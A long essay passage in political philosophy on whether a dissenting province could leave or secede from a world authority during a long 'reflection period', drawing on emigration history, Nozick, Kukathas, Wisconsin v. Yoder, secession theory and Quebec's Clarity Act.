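Studies of the great European emigrations have found mixed evidence for the claim that exit weakens voice. In his 1978 essay, Hirschman cited a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found fewer socialist votes where emigration was higher. He thought many potential revolutionaries had emigrated, and that their absence might have made it safer for European governments to extend the vote to more of the people who stayed.

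The Italian pattern could have other causes, since places that people left may have differed politically from the start. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2019) addressed this problem in Sweden by using local frosts and travel costs. Severe frosts set off a first wave of emigration to the United States, and travel costs within Sweden affected how many people could go. Early emigrants drew others after them, so frost and travel costs together strongly predicted how many people a place would lose over the next fifty years. The comparison is fair as long as frost and travel costs did not affect local politics except through emigration.

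*Exit, Voice and Political Change* reports that places that lost more people to emigration had more members in the labour movement, more strikers and higher turnout at elections. It also reports higher welfare spending there and a greater chance of more inclusive political institutions. If emigration had simply drained these places of critics, it would have had the opposite effect. Perhaps a farmhand with a brother in Minnesota could risk a strike because he had somewhere to go if he lost his job.

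Germany looks very different. More than a million Germans left for the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice* (Barsbai and Rapoport, 2026) argues that the loss of so many liberals weakened German democracy for generations. It reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in emigration between 1848 and 1854 was associated with a rise of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations in the Nazi vote share.

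An abstract for a talk on the same research, *Selective emigration after Germany's failed 1848 revolutions*, attributes 10 to 20 per cent of the Nazi vote in 1928 to this emigration. The Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote that year, so the effect was about half a percentage point at most. The link is also uncertain because much else happened to these districts in the eighty years between the emigration and the vote. But Barsbai and Rapoport found no similar effect from earlier and later waves, when people left mainly for economic reasons.

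That difference may help explain Sweden, where bad harvests started the mass emigration. Losing hungry farmers probably weakened political opposition less than losing defeated revolutionaries did. People who left a reflection period because they disagreed with its direction would be more like the Germans of 1848, and those who stayed might be worse off without them for a long time.

All these researchers measured actual departures. A successful threat to leave, like the Wallenbergs', may produce no departure to count. The studies are therefore better evidence about what happens to the people left behind than about how much the possibility of leaving restrains a government.

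### East Germany

After building the Wall, East Germany still let some people out, and *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) describes how it tried to choose them carefully. Officials normally rejected a first application to leave. Applicants might lose their jobs or university places, and the secret police harassed them. Anyone who persisted had shown serious opposition, so the government could get rid of likely troublemakers by letting them go.

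In late 1983, under foreign pressure, the government relaxed the rules, and about 65,200 more people left. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* compares how crime changed after the reform in counties that lost many people and counties that lost few (a difference-in-differences design). Crime at first fell more where more people had left, as the government had hoped, and ordinary crime stayed lower. But several years later, political crimes connected with the border rose sharply in the same places, as more people tried to cross illegally.

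Petitions to the government suggest that demand for emigration had grown. Emigrants could help friends and relatives from abroad, and their neighbours had learned that defying the state was a good way to get permission to leave. An internal government report estimated that each permitted exit generally produced one or two new applicants. At that rate, the 65,200 departures would have produced between 65,000 and 130,000 new applicants.

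In September 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and they began leaving in large numbers. About 340,000 East Germans, roughly 2 per cent of the population, moved to West Germany that year. Protest grew at the same time, from around 70,000 marchers in Leipzig on 9 October to several times as many two weeks later.

Hirschman (1993) admitted in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that the East German case was more complicated than his usual pattern, in which people either left or protested. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist who had closely watched the Leipzig protests, had already pointed out the conflict with Hirschman's theory. Some demonstrators shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". Activists told Hirschman that the reply could mean that they were staying although they disliked it, or that the government would not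 get rid of them.

The departures gave people who wanted to stay a reason to demand reform, because they could see neighbours and colleagues leaving and a government unable to stop them. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, builds a theory of collective action around this interaction between departures and demands for reform. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* identifies the mass flight and the demonstrations as the two key factors in the regime's fall.

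Most East Germans were better off without that regime, but its fall is a poor model for disciplining an authority that people want to keep. The pressure ended the government, and within a year the state, before either could reform. If a body that enforced limits on irreversible acts collapsed, the limits could end too. East Germans also had a larger, richer German state next door that accepted them as citizens. People in a reflection period that covered all of humanity would have no such place to go unless some group had already built one.

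### What would the authority lose?

The mountain province might have three million people in a world of ten billion, or 0.03 per cent of humanity. If it left only the discussion, officials might mostly be relieved to lose its criticism. Closed regimes have often expelled their loudest critics, as East Germany did with the dissident singer Wolf Biermann in 1976.

Any departure might embarrass officials who claimed to speak for all of humanity, and that could restrain them if they cared about the claim. But they could defend the claim by calling those who left unreasonable. That defense would be less convincing if dozens of provinces with different beliefs left for the same reason.

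The authority would have more to lose if the province left its jurisdiction, though how much more would depend on what the province had. Losing a province of subsistence farmers would hardly affect the budget. A province with the only factory for an essential medicine could demand a great deal, whether or not its complaint was just. As with capital flight, bargaining power would go to those with something valuable to withhold, and a poor group might have none, however badly it was treated.

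If the province threatened to leave the restraint, the authority might send troops. Clark, Golder and Golder's model leaves out this option, and the government in it can only make concessions or let people go.

In the observatory example, suppose the authority could keep the province by force, and that an unwilling province was worth as much to it as a willing one. Returning the observatory leaves the authority with 25, while using force leaves it with 35 minus the cost of force. It will return the observatory only if force costs more than 10, which is what the observatory is worth. If force costs less than that, the authority has no reason to listen, however valuable the province is. When the province threatens to abandon the limits, other countries may help pay for the troops.

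The AI soldiers and police that MacAskill worries about would make it easier for an authority to use force. If machines also did most of the work, the authority would need fewer taxpayers and scientists, and would lose less when they left. It could then tolerate many departures, or prevent them, without treating anyone better.

The effect of a departure would also depend on how the authority is funded. If it relied on yearly contributions from its members, a departure would reduce its next budget, and its officials would have to explain why. If it had a large income of its own, for instance from selling licences to use Earth orbits, its officials would be like the managers of the Nigerian railway, who could keep losing their most demanding customers without running short of money.

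## Can groups live under their own rules while the rest of humanity reflects?

Several philosophers have designed societies in which people who disagree can live apart. Their designs weren't meant for a reflection period, but they help in working out whether a province could leave a world authority's jurisdiction while still obeying its limits on irreversible acts. The best-known design is the framework for utopia in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

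### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick asks the reader to imagine a world to live in, including its other inhabitants. Each of them can stay or imagine another world and move there, and the inhabitants of that world can do the same. Many worlds would empty quickly. In a stable world, everyone stays because none of them can imagine another stable world they would rather live in. Nozick uses the term "association" for a world that all its inhabitants may leave, and "east-berlin" for one that some of them may not.

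Tyrants do badly under these rules. If a man imagines a world in which he is absolute monarch, his subjects can imagine the same world without him and move there. Nozick extends this to groups of any size:

*An association A is stable only if it contains no smaller group S whose members would all be better off in an association of their own.*

This condition limits how much anyone can take. Suppose ten people produce 100 between them, and any nine of them would produce 81, so the tenth person contributes 19. If he demands 60, the other nine share 40, or about 4.4 each, when they could have 9 each without him. They will accept him only if he takes 19 or less.

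He need not accept less than 19, either. If one group offers him 10, another that would gain as much from his company can offer 11, and the bidding rises to 19. Nozick concludes that in a stable association each person receives their marginal contribution, meaning how much better off the others are for having them. The exception is a world whose members all prefer another rule, such as equal shares, because anyone who dislikes that rule will move.

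These numbers come from an example that troubled Nozick, in which a community's output is the square of its number of members. Ten people cannot each receive 19, because that would take 190 and they produce only 100. If they share equally, each gets 10, but each would get 11 in a community of eleven and 12 in a community of twelve. People would keep leaving for larger communities, and no community would be stable. Nozick offered only an informal argument and admitted that he had not shown that stable associations must exist.

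A reflection period could have this problem in an extreme form. If one launch could ruin the pause, the pause is worth nothing unless every province keeps to it. Each province then contributes the pause's entire value, but a hundred provinces cannot each receive that much in return. Nozick's result is therefore more useful for thinking about taxes and public services than about restraint.

Nozick's rules also bar people from imagining others in a way they know will make those others want to stay. Otherwise, someone could imagine slaves whose greatest wish was to be his slaves, and they would never leave. Real parents can't choose what their children want, but they do influence it. A community that could design its children, like the one in the mountain province, could do exactly what Nozick prohibited.

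### Many communities on one planet

On Earth, the nearest equivalent is a wide range of communities that people may found, join if the members accept them, and leave. A minimal state stops these communities from attacking one another and does little else. A community's own rules can be much stricter. Nozick thinks a small commune may refuse to let any member opt out of equal sharing, although a nation may not impose the same rule on its citizens.

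Nozick finds it incredible that one society could be best for everyone, because people differ so much. Even if such a society existed, he thinks nobody could discover it just by thinking. He imagines cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and asks whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. In either case, he favors a framework in which many communities try different rules, and people join the ones they like and abandon or modify the rest. This process can weed out bad societies without anyone knowing in advance what a good one looks like.

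That is a serious challenge to anyone who expects ten thousand years of debate to settle what humanity should aim for. But debate and experiment could work together, since people who had watched a thousand communities succeed or fail would have much more to debate than the cavemen did.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls for a morally exploratory world, according to Reason's review, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*. He endorses charter cities, which have their own laws within a larger country, as a possible way to try out different cultures, economies and political systems. He also supports "fairly free migration", so that people can leave unattractive societies for better ones. He hopes this variety will help prevent lock-in.

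Charter cities would suit a reflection period because a country can usually undo them. If it lets one city try new property laws, it can repeal them twenty years later, though the people who relied on them would lose something. But migration shows where people want to live, which is not always where people behave well. Aristotle and many other talented Greeks moved to Athens while thousands of slaves worked in the city's houses and mines. The slaves could not leave in protest, and neither can animals or people not yet born.

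Even when people can move, the fact that they stay may be weak evidence that they are content. In Nozick's imagined worlds, anyone who stays must be content, because they can leave without difficulty. In the real world, people have to find out about other communities and pay to reach them, and their own community may try to keep them ignorant. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that people might stay in a community they dislike because moving is too expensive or because somebody forces them to stay. A province would therefore have to show that leaving is easy before it could cite a lack of departures as evidence that its people are content.

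Bader also notes that people in Nozick's framework may choose their community but not the framework itself. This applies most obviously to those Nozick calls imperialistic utopians, who want to force everyone into one kind of society. They may live by their principles in their own communities, but the minimal state stops them from imposing those principles on others. Bader defends this limit by arguing that everyone's wishes about their own community can in principle be satisfied together, whereas their wishes about other people's communities cannot.

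This defence is less helpful in a reflection period, where many of the deepest disagreements are about everyone's future. For example, some people may want to fill the galaxy with life, while others want to leave most of it untouched. Giving each side its own province would let people live with others who share their view, but it would not settle what happens to the galaxy.

### Islands with their own laws

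The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago*, describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy of authorities. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the sea is the liberal society and the islands are the associations people form. Each association makes and enforces its own rules, and members who will not comply leave or are thrown out. Norton adds that freedom of association is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom, because it lets them live together according to their beliefs.

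Kukathas would let these groups live largely by their own rules. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) quotes him calling leaving "the individual's only fundamental right". In his view, all other rights either follow from it or come from the community. The mountain province could ban books and expect obedience to its priests, and outsiders could not interfere. But it could not stop anyone from leaving, even if its own laws forbade it.

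Another philosopher, Will Kymlicka, thinks liberals should oppose a culture's restrictions on its own members, because he values cultures for the choices they make possible. Kukathas replies that many cultures do not prize personal autonomy, and that whim and accident shape much of people's lives even when they do prize it. He would therefore tolerate illiberal communities without trying to make them more liberal.

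The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives more thought to enforcement. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), he imagines a wizard who reveals an empty chain of islands and offers a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, and lesbian separatists found another. A central government called UniGov keeps the peace between them, and it has several powers:

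- It commands the only army, which stops communities from invading one another or causing harm such as dangerous climate change.
- It blocks broadcasts and imports that a community does not want.
- It gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave, and will destroy a city that tries to hold them back.
- It regulates how parents bring up children, and sends every child a teacher who describes the other communities and explains how to leave.

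UniGov also collects taxes. It charges people extra if they send their children to one community's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper. Its capital takes in anyone who has nowhere else to go.

Alexander doubts that many people would use such freedom. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes and gun laws, or to Canada, but few move for political reasons because they have houses, jobs and friends where they are. He still thinks the freedom to leave is worth a lot to people who suffer serious oppression, such as the Jews who left Eastern Europe and the Black Americans who left the South. If he is right on both points, a right to leave protects people better against persecution than against incompetent government, since they will tolerate a good deal of the latter before they move.

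His islands also have empty land, which Earth mostly lacks, though some people hope Mars could become a separate society. On a full planet, a person who leaves one community needs another to let them in. A review from a London think tank, the IEA (2021), defends communities that keep newcomers out, such as a minority that sells houses only to speakers of its language. The review counts both forced association and restrictions on moving as losses of freedom. If every province could refuse newcomers, a person might be free to leave their province but unable to enter another.

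Rich countries can also weaken the right to leave by relying on other countries to restrict exit. Macklin (2024), in *Exit Rights, Seamless Borders and the New Carceral State*, describes how European Union members now control migration partly through exit restrictions in the countries that migrants come from or pass through. International law recognises a human right to leave any country, but Macklin thinks it is quietly eroding. Self-governing provinces could make similar deals with one another to keep people from leaving.

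### When is a right to leave real?

Leslie Green's *Rights of Exit* (1998) argues that members of a strict church or community need other rights besides the right to leave. People often tell unhappy members to leave, but hardly anyone would let a government censor its citizens merely because they could emigrate. To justify giving groups more freedom than governments have, their defenders must show that leaving a group is much less risky than leaving a country. That may not be true for someone whose family, work and faith all belong to one community.

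Nozick saw part of the problem. He thought "don't join" was a better answer to a dissatisfied person than "leave", because someone who has spent much of their life in a community has put down roots there. He suggested that people joining a community could sign a contract entitling them to compensation if it later changed its character. That would help people who join as adults, but not children born in the community, who never had the chance to stay out or negotiate terms.

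In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, the philosopher Susan Okin (2002) argued that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up believing that their duty is to serve their families. Each of these makes it harder to earn a living elsewhere, or even to think seriously about leaving. Women who can't easily leave are also easier to ignore at home, just as the authority can more easily ignore a province when it knows the province's threat to leave is a bluff.

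Fagan makes a similar objection to Kukathas, who thinks that wishing to leave is enough to trigger the right to do so. A woman's culture may have shaped her thinking so that she never forms the wish. Baccarini and Perhat conclude in *Living According to Conscience* that people need the practical ability to leave as well as freedom from coercion.

Brian Barry asked which of the costs of leaving a state should do something about. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), he sorted them into three kinds:

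- Intrinsic costs are part of what it means to leave, and no government could remove them. A person who leaves a church loses its sacraments.
- Associative costs arise when other people use their own freedom, as when former friends stop visiting.
- External costs are penalties that the group has no right to impose, as when an employer sacks someone for changing religion.

Barry thought the state should act against external costs. For example, it can stop a mother from having her son sacked for leaving the group, though it cannot order her to love him.

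Some groups can make the intrinsic costs of leaving very high. Slate Star Codex, Alexander's blog, describes traditional Romani law, in which purity rules make all outsiders unclean. Anyone the community expels must live among people they have learned to regard as polluted, so the community's court has great power without having to lock anyone in. A government could offer the exile a flat and a job, but the exile would still find the neighbours repulsive.

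Kukathas would not make the right to leave depend on how much people lose by leaving. He argued in the 1990s that people can freely choose to take substantial risks, so a choice to leave may be free even when leaving is risky. This argument has some merit, since a company that doubles an employee's salary gives her more to lose by resigning but doesn't make her less free to resign. Green accepted the point about risk but thought the issue was whether the risks of leaving a group are low enough to make other rights unnecessary.

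Barry's scheme explains why the salary example is misleading. The company has a right to offer more money, while a community has no right to beat people who try to leave. Both discourage people from leaving, but only the violence gives the state a reason to step in.

Dividing property when members leave is harder. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a case Green cites, two men expelled from a colony of Hutterites, Christians who own everything in common, sued for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused, to protect the group's religious autonomy. A man could therefore work on such a farm for thirty years and leave with nothing. But if everyone who left could take a full share, a few departures might force the colony to sell its land, and then nobody could live that way any more.

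Rouméas (2023), in *The right to a fair exit*, offers a middle course between these outcomes. She defines a fair exit as the right to end an association without excessive or undue costs, and wants the two sides to divide those costs fairly. A person leaving a Hutterite colony might receive enough money to rent a home and learn a trade, while the colony kept the land. In a province of three million people, a public fund could pay for this without ruining anyone.

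### The Amish and two years of school

*Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1972, involved all these difficulties. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers from conservative Amish communities, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, kept their 14- and 15-year-old children at home after the eighth grade because they believed high school would teach worldly values and endanger their children's salvation. A local court fined each father five dollars.

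The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It held that another year or two of school would do little to advance the state's aims, because Amish children learned farming and housework at home and the community supported its own members. Wisconsin had argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life outside. The court called this argument speculative, since nobody had shown that many children left or that those who did became a burden on society.

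Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He pointed out that the case was about the children's futures, yet only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she agreed with her father. Another child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and would have to break with the Amish to do it. Douglas thought the courts should ask the other two children what they wanted.

The Amish respect an important choice by letting people decide as young adults whether to be baptized into the church. Shunning mainly affects those who break their vows after baptism, and someone who leaves before it can usually stay on good terms with their family. A person born in the community therefore has something close to Nozick's option of not joining.

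But a young woman who declines baptism at 20 still has only eight years of schooling. Her parents created this disadvantage years earlier, for what they thought were good reasons. Nobody penalises her for leaving, so Barry's three kinds of cost do not quite capture it. The court asked whether people like her would become a burden on Wisconsin, when it would have been fairer to ask whether they could live well there.

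Kukathas's principles favour the parents, since he would keep the state out of a community's internal affairs. Alexander's principles would send a UniGov teacher into Amish schools. Alexander's is the better answer for a child who may want to leave, and a few hours of lessons a week about the outside world would intrude less than two years of high school. But the Amish objected to outside influence as well as to the hours, and a lesson that presents their faith as one option among many contradicts what they teach.

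### Who would let people out?

Frieda Yoder could at least speak to a judge who did not belong to her church. Suppose instead that she lived in the mountain province after it had left the world authority's jurisdiction, and that she wanted to leave. The judges, police and border guards would all answer to the community she was trying to leave. Foreign inspectors would still visit, but their job would be to prevent irreversible acts, so they would look for rockets and dangerous laboratories and would have no mandate to help an unhappy girl.

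The province's independence would therefore make it harder for her to get away. While it was part of a larger country, she could take a bus to the next city and look for work. Now she would need a passport from her own government and permission to live somewhere else. Leaving her group, which Green compares with leaving a state, would now require leaving a state as well. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, recognises that a right to leave depends on the group, the leaver's position in it and the society that might take them in. Independence would change all three, probably for the worse.

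A world authority could respond by making independence conditional. It might recognise the province only if people could leave, children learned about other places, and foreign embassies could shelter anyone who asked. These conditions are sensible, and a province that refused them would give everyone a reason to worry about the people inside. However, someone would have to enforce the conditions.

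Nozick would have a central authority protect each person's right to leave and keep communities from seizing one another. He admits he has nothing special to add on how to control a body powerful enough to do this. He also leaves open what people could take with them, what they might owe for their education, and how to inform children whose parents would rather they did not know. Kukathas is warier of government. *The Inviolable Conscience* (Mises Review, 2005) notes his sympathy for some forms of anarchism, but he does not rule out a role for the state.

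In *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (2001), Kukathas argues that a belief in individual freedom can lead to two different societies, and that someone who loves liberty might not accept either. The mountain province presents much the same choice. It may mistreat its members if outsiders leave it alone, but to guarantee every member's freedom to leave, outsiders would need enough power to overrule this province and every other one, which is the kind of power self-government was supposed to protect people from.

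Neighbours without such power could still accept anyone who reached them. This would help people whose government was willing to let them go, but not people behind a guarded border. West Germany accepted East Germans as citizens, but the Wall still kept most of them in.

The enforcer's power could be narrower than that of an ordinary government. It can help people leave without choosing their religion or running their hospitals, and outsiders can check fairly easily whether people who ask to leave are getting out. The lessons for children are more dangerous, because someone has to decide what counts as the "non-brainwashed view of the world" that Alexander wants them to give. If the world authority wrote the lessons, it could teach every child that its own reflection period was going well.

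Several bodies could share the work. For example, a league of provinces might supply the teachers, and each province could choose which foreign embassies would shelter its citizens. Nozick suggests that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from one another. Dividing responsibility would make it harder for one group of officials to abuse the system everywhere, but it would also make it easier for a province to choose lenient partners who avoided difficult questions.

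A self-governing province would still be within reach of the authority's soldiers. Running its own taxes, courts and schools would nevertheless give dissenters some protection, since officials who control fewer parts of people's lives have fewer ways to punish dissent. But the authority could use stories of trapped women and children, some of which might be true, as a pretext for taking the province back.

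## Would a right to secede improve or spoil the shared deliberation?

A recognised right to secede would make it harder for the authority to take the province back. It would also affect debates while the province was still a member, because its delegates could threaten to leave whenever they lost a vote. Whether that would improve the deliberation depends partly on who has the right to secede, and philosophers disagree about who does.

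### Who may secede?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan (a different person from the economist James Buchanan, who modelled secession as a limit on taxes) thinks a group may break away without the state's consent only as a last resort against serious injustice. Philosophers call this a remedial right and compare it to a right of revolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* lists the injustices he has in mind:

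- genocide or other large-scale violations of basic human rights;
- unjust annexation;
- persistent violation of an agreement that gave the group self-government.

Christopher Wellman defends a primary right to secede, which a group can have without having been wronged. In his view, a group may secede if most people in its territory vote to leave, if it can run a well-functioning state, and if the state it leaves can still function. He thinks a state may rule a territory only because it does necessary work there, such as protecting people's rights, so its claim lapses once the residents can do that work themselves and the rest of the country can manage without them. In *Choice Theories of Secession*, Speetzen and Wellman distinguish this view from nationalist theories, under which only culturally distinct groups have a primary right.

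Suppose the authority treats the mountain province fairly. Its people can worship, vote and trade, and their only complaint is that they must obey the limits of a reflection period they did not want. Allen Buchanan's theory gives them no right to secede, though it leaves room for self-government within the existing state. Wellman's theory lets them form their own state if they meet his three conditions. A nationalist would first ask whether they are a people.

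Wellman's conditions, however, don't cover what the new state may do to everyone else. Both the province and the rest of the world could have excellent courts and hospitals the day before the province's ships left for other stars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that Wellman counts the risk that either state will fail to function but ignores the risk that the split will start a war in the region, which could be at least as bad.

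The encyclopedia argues that the risk of violence should decide which theory applies. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, and Sweden would have been unreasonable to demand proof of injustice first. Croatia's secession from Yugoslavia set off a war that many people could have predicted, so a stricter test makes sense there. When a secession is likely to cause mass violence, outsiders have no duty to stand aside, and the encyclopedia concludes that the group has no right to secede unless it is escaping something terrible.

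By that reasoning, a province that left the jurisdiction but still admitted inspectors would be in Norway's position. If it stopped observing the restraint, it would put the whole long-run future at risk, and even a serious grievance might not justify that.

The remedial theory protects holdouts more than it first appears to. If the authority imposed its rule on a country that had never joined, the country could complain of annexation even if the authority governed it well. Allen Buchanan himself asks how long such claims last. If they expire after a few centuries, the authority could outlast them, since the reflection period might run for thousands of years.

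But a remedial right does little about the danger Dai and Hanson describe, an authority that is kind but mistaken. Rulers could let a debate go stale for three centuries without violating anyone's basic rights. Under the theory, just states are immune from secession, which gives rulers a reason to be just but doesn't give them a reason to think well.

Some philosophers have considered a right to secede for permanent minorities, meaning groups whose basic values the political system will always reject. The encyclopedia's example is a religious group that wants a theocracy but lives in a state that firmly separates religion from government. People who lose a democratic vote can usually take comfort that they may win the next one, but members of this group cannot. The mountain province is in a very similar situation. The philosopher Anna Stilz thinks such groups deserve a response, but that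 it should usually be more self-government rather than secession. They would also have to show that their minority status was permanent, which would be hard after ten years of lost votes and much easier after a thousand.

### Should the rules mention secession?

A group might have a moral right to secede even if it would be unwise to write that right into a constitution. In *Constitutionalism and Secession*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1991) argued against including such a right. He thought a constitution should encourage the hard work of democratic politics, which means arguing from principle and accepting defeat. A minority with a right to leave can avoid this work by leaving when it loses, or by threatening to leave and so gaining something close to a veto.

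Sunstein also expected the right to raise the stakes of ordinary disputes. A quarrel over a pipeline or a school budget could turn into one about whether the country should exist. He also expected people to cooperate less on long-term projects. A province asked to help pay for a laboratory that will take forty years to produce results would want to know whether its partners will stay that long. Losing this kind of cooperation would be especially serious for a reflection period, which consists almost entirely of long-term cooperation.

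Allen Buchanan replied that Sunstein had overlooked the possibility of a right to secede that is hard to exercise. The American constitution allows amendments but makes them difficult, and a constitution could treat secession the same way by requiring large majorities and waiting periods. The philosopher Daniel Weinstock took the same side in *Constitutionalizing the right to secede* (2001), arguing that a demanding procedure can restrain secession better than a constitution that doesn't mention it. Ethiopia's constitution has such a procedure. The country still had a civil war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022, though Tigray had not tried to use the procedure to leave.

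Sunstein's critics are right that leaving secession out of a constitution does not prevent threats to secede. Canada's constitution had no provision on secession, yet Quebec held referendums on sovereignty in 1980 and 1995. The second failed by about one percentage point, and nobody had agreed beforehand what would happen if it passed.

There is also some evidence that vagueness does harm. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019), in *From Catalonia to California*, compiled a dataset of how the world's constitutions treated secession between 1789 and 2015. They found that ambiguous constitutions let secessionist movements gather support, but that these movements met with more violence and were no more likely to succeed. They recommend that constitutions address the question directly. This only partly supports Weinstock, since a plain ban would also address it directly. Countries may also leave their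 constitutions vague because conflict over secession is already severe, in which case the conflict would explain the vagueness.

A secession clause can matter even when the stronger side can ignore it. *Constitutional secession clauses* (Chen and Ordeshook, 1994) explains why with a game between three members of a federation. Under certain conditions, the game has two stable outcomes. In one, a badly treated member leaves and the others let it go. In the other, it stays because they would punish it for leaving. The members and their resources are the same in both, so the outcome depends on which one everybody expects. A written clause can settle that expectation, a little like a rule about which side of the road to drive on.

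A right to leave may also persuade people to join. Allen Buchanan pointed out that countries unsure how a union will turn out may want a right to leave before they agree to form it. Governments deciding whether to enter a reflection period would know even less about what they were joining. If the right brought in fifty countries that would otherwise have stayed out, it might strengthen the reflection period even if three of them later left.

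### Quebec and the duty to negotiate

After the 1995 referendum, the federal government asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could secede on its own authority. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court answered that neither the constitution nor international law gave Quebec that right. But the court also held that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave in answer to a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a constitutional duty to negotiate.

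The court did not decide how those negotiations should end. Quebec could not use its vote to dictate terms, however large the majority, and the other governments could not ignore the vote. The talks would be between two legitimate majorities, Quebec's and Canada's, and would have to respect the rights of minorities in both. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Supreme Court Breaks New Ground* lists some of the issues the talks would cover, including the national debt, borders and the protection of Indigenous peoples.

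In effect, the court used both theories. On international law, its position was close to Allen Buchanan's, since it reserved unilateral secession for colonies, peoples under foreign domination, and possibly peoples shut out of their own government. Under Canada's constitution, though, Quebec would not have to prove any injustice to start the talks. In *The Veil, the Scales and the Sword*, Bossacoma sees this as a moderate form of the primary right and thinks courts should make secession difficult but not impossible.

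The judges left it to politicians to decide what counted as clear. Canada's Parliament responded with *An Act to give effect to the requirement for clarity* (2000), known as the Clarity Act, which gives the House of Commons thirty days to decide whether a province's question is clear, or seventy if an election interrupts. According to the legal commentary *The Clarity Act*, the federal government may not negotiate if the House decides the question is unclear. Parliament declared in advance that a question is unclear if it asks only for a mandate to negotiate, or if it obscures the choice by mentioning other arrangements, such as an economic partnership. Quebec had asked the first kind of question in 1980 and a version of the second in 1995.

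If the province votes to leave, the Commons must also decide whether the majority was clear. The act sets no percentage, so members of parliament, most of them from other provinces, can choose the standard after seeing the result. The House of Commons of Canada's *An Act to repeal the Clarity Act*, a bill introduced in the current parliament, objects that this decision belongs to the Québécois, not the federal government. Policy Options' *Pourquoi une réforme de la loi sur la clarté est nécessaire* (2026) instead calls for a reform that would let the federal government act in time if a province calls a referendum.

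A reflection period could adopt the duty to negotiate. The mountain province would then get a serious hearing without having to show that anyone had wronged it, but it could not break up the arrangement by itself. The world authority should not decide whether a vote to leave it was clear, because it would have a strong incentive to rule that the question was confusing.

The Canadian approach also depends on outside countries to judge the two sides. The court expected that if talks failed and Quebec left anyway, other countries would consider how both sides had behaved before recognising the new state, which gives each side a reason to behave well. A reflection period that included all of humanity would have no outside countries. The nearest substitute would be the other provinces, if they could recognise a new state without the authority's permission.

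### What a threat does to an argument

Canada's courts and politicians wanted a fair and peaceful outcome. In a reflection period, people also need to reach the right conclusions, so a procedure that keeps the peace could still spoil the deliberation.

Imagine that the world assembly is debating whether animals should have legal rights that would end livestock farming. The mountain province is against it, because its scripture gives people dominion over animals. The majority is tired of the argument and proposes to close the question permanently. The province threatens to secede, and the assembly agrees to hear its case for another twenty years. In this case the threat has helped the debate, because the majority would otherwise have stopped listening, and the province's philosophers may have a point that nobody else has noticed.

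Now suppose the province also has the only large deposit of a metal that power grids everywhere need. It threatens to leave unless the assembly votes against animal rights, and the assembly gives in, though nobody has changed their mind about animals. Later generations might mistake the vote for evidence of what humanity believed after careful thought, when the assembly voted that way to keep its access to the metal.

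In the first case the threat to secede won more time and a hearing, while in the second it determined the verdict. This distinction is useful, though not perfectly sharp, since twenty more years of debate also means twenty more years of slaughterhouses. A procedure that lets a group demand a hearing, but makes it hard to demand anything else, would keep most of the threat's benefits.

The legal scholar Tushnet (2025) is more comfortable with bargaining over unrelated subjects. In *E Uno Plures*, he discusses negotiated separation as a response to severe political polarisation, and argues that trade-offs between topics can protect vulnerable minorities inside the departing group. For example, a new state might guarantee schools for its religious dissenters in return for access to a port. Such bargains are a sensible way for people who disagree to live next to each other, but a reflection period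 is meant to find out which of them is right, and bargaining is a bad way to do that.

Sunstein may also be wrong that a right to leave always raises the stakes. If a group can never leave, losing a vote on something it holds sacred is a permanent defeat, so its delegates may fight over every agenda and choice of chairman. If it knows it could leave as a last resort, it has less to fear from listening, or even from conceding a point. This seems most plausible for groups that fear being trapped and least plausible for groups that stand to gain by leaving.

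Threats to secede can also hurt the politicians who make them. Global News' *Poll suggests PQ referendum pledge cost party majority* (2026) reports a poll suggesting that the Parti Québécois, Quebec's main separatist party, might have won a majority in October 2026 if it had not promised a referendum in its first term. Its leader, now preparing to govern with a minority, says a referendum is not an immediate priority, according to Global News' *PQ leader says referendum not immediate priority as he prepares to lead* (2026). The poll is weak evidence, because people are poor at saying how they would have voted in other circumstances. Still, leaders will find it hard to threaten secession if their own voters want to stay.

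### Setting the hurdles

Requiring a large majority makes bluffing harder. If a province needs only half its voters, a leader with 52 per cent support can threaten to leave over a budget. If it needs 60 per cent, the leader has to find a grievance that more people share, and people who fear for their religion are more likely to agree on leaving than people who want a bigger subsidy. The threshold should be set in advance, as it was for Montenegro's 2006 vote on leaving its union with Serbia, which required 55 per cent in favour and got 55.5. But a very high threshold would make the right unusable in practice. At 90 per cent, the authority could block any departure by encouraging enough of its supporters to move to the province.

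A waiting period before secession mainly weakens threats to leave over particular decisions. If leaving takes ten years, a province cannot use the threat to win next month's vote on animals, but a deep objection to the whole project will still be there when the wait ends. The wait also gives the majority time to offer something better, though the authority could use the same time to cut the province's funding or arrest its leaders, so the rules would have to protect the province in the meantime. How long the wait should be depends on how long the reflection lasts. Ten years would be short in a reflection of ten thousand years, but would amount to a refusal in one lasting only a few years, as *For A Deep Reflection* imagines.

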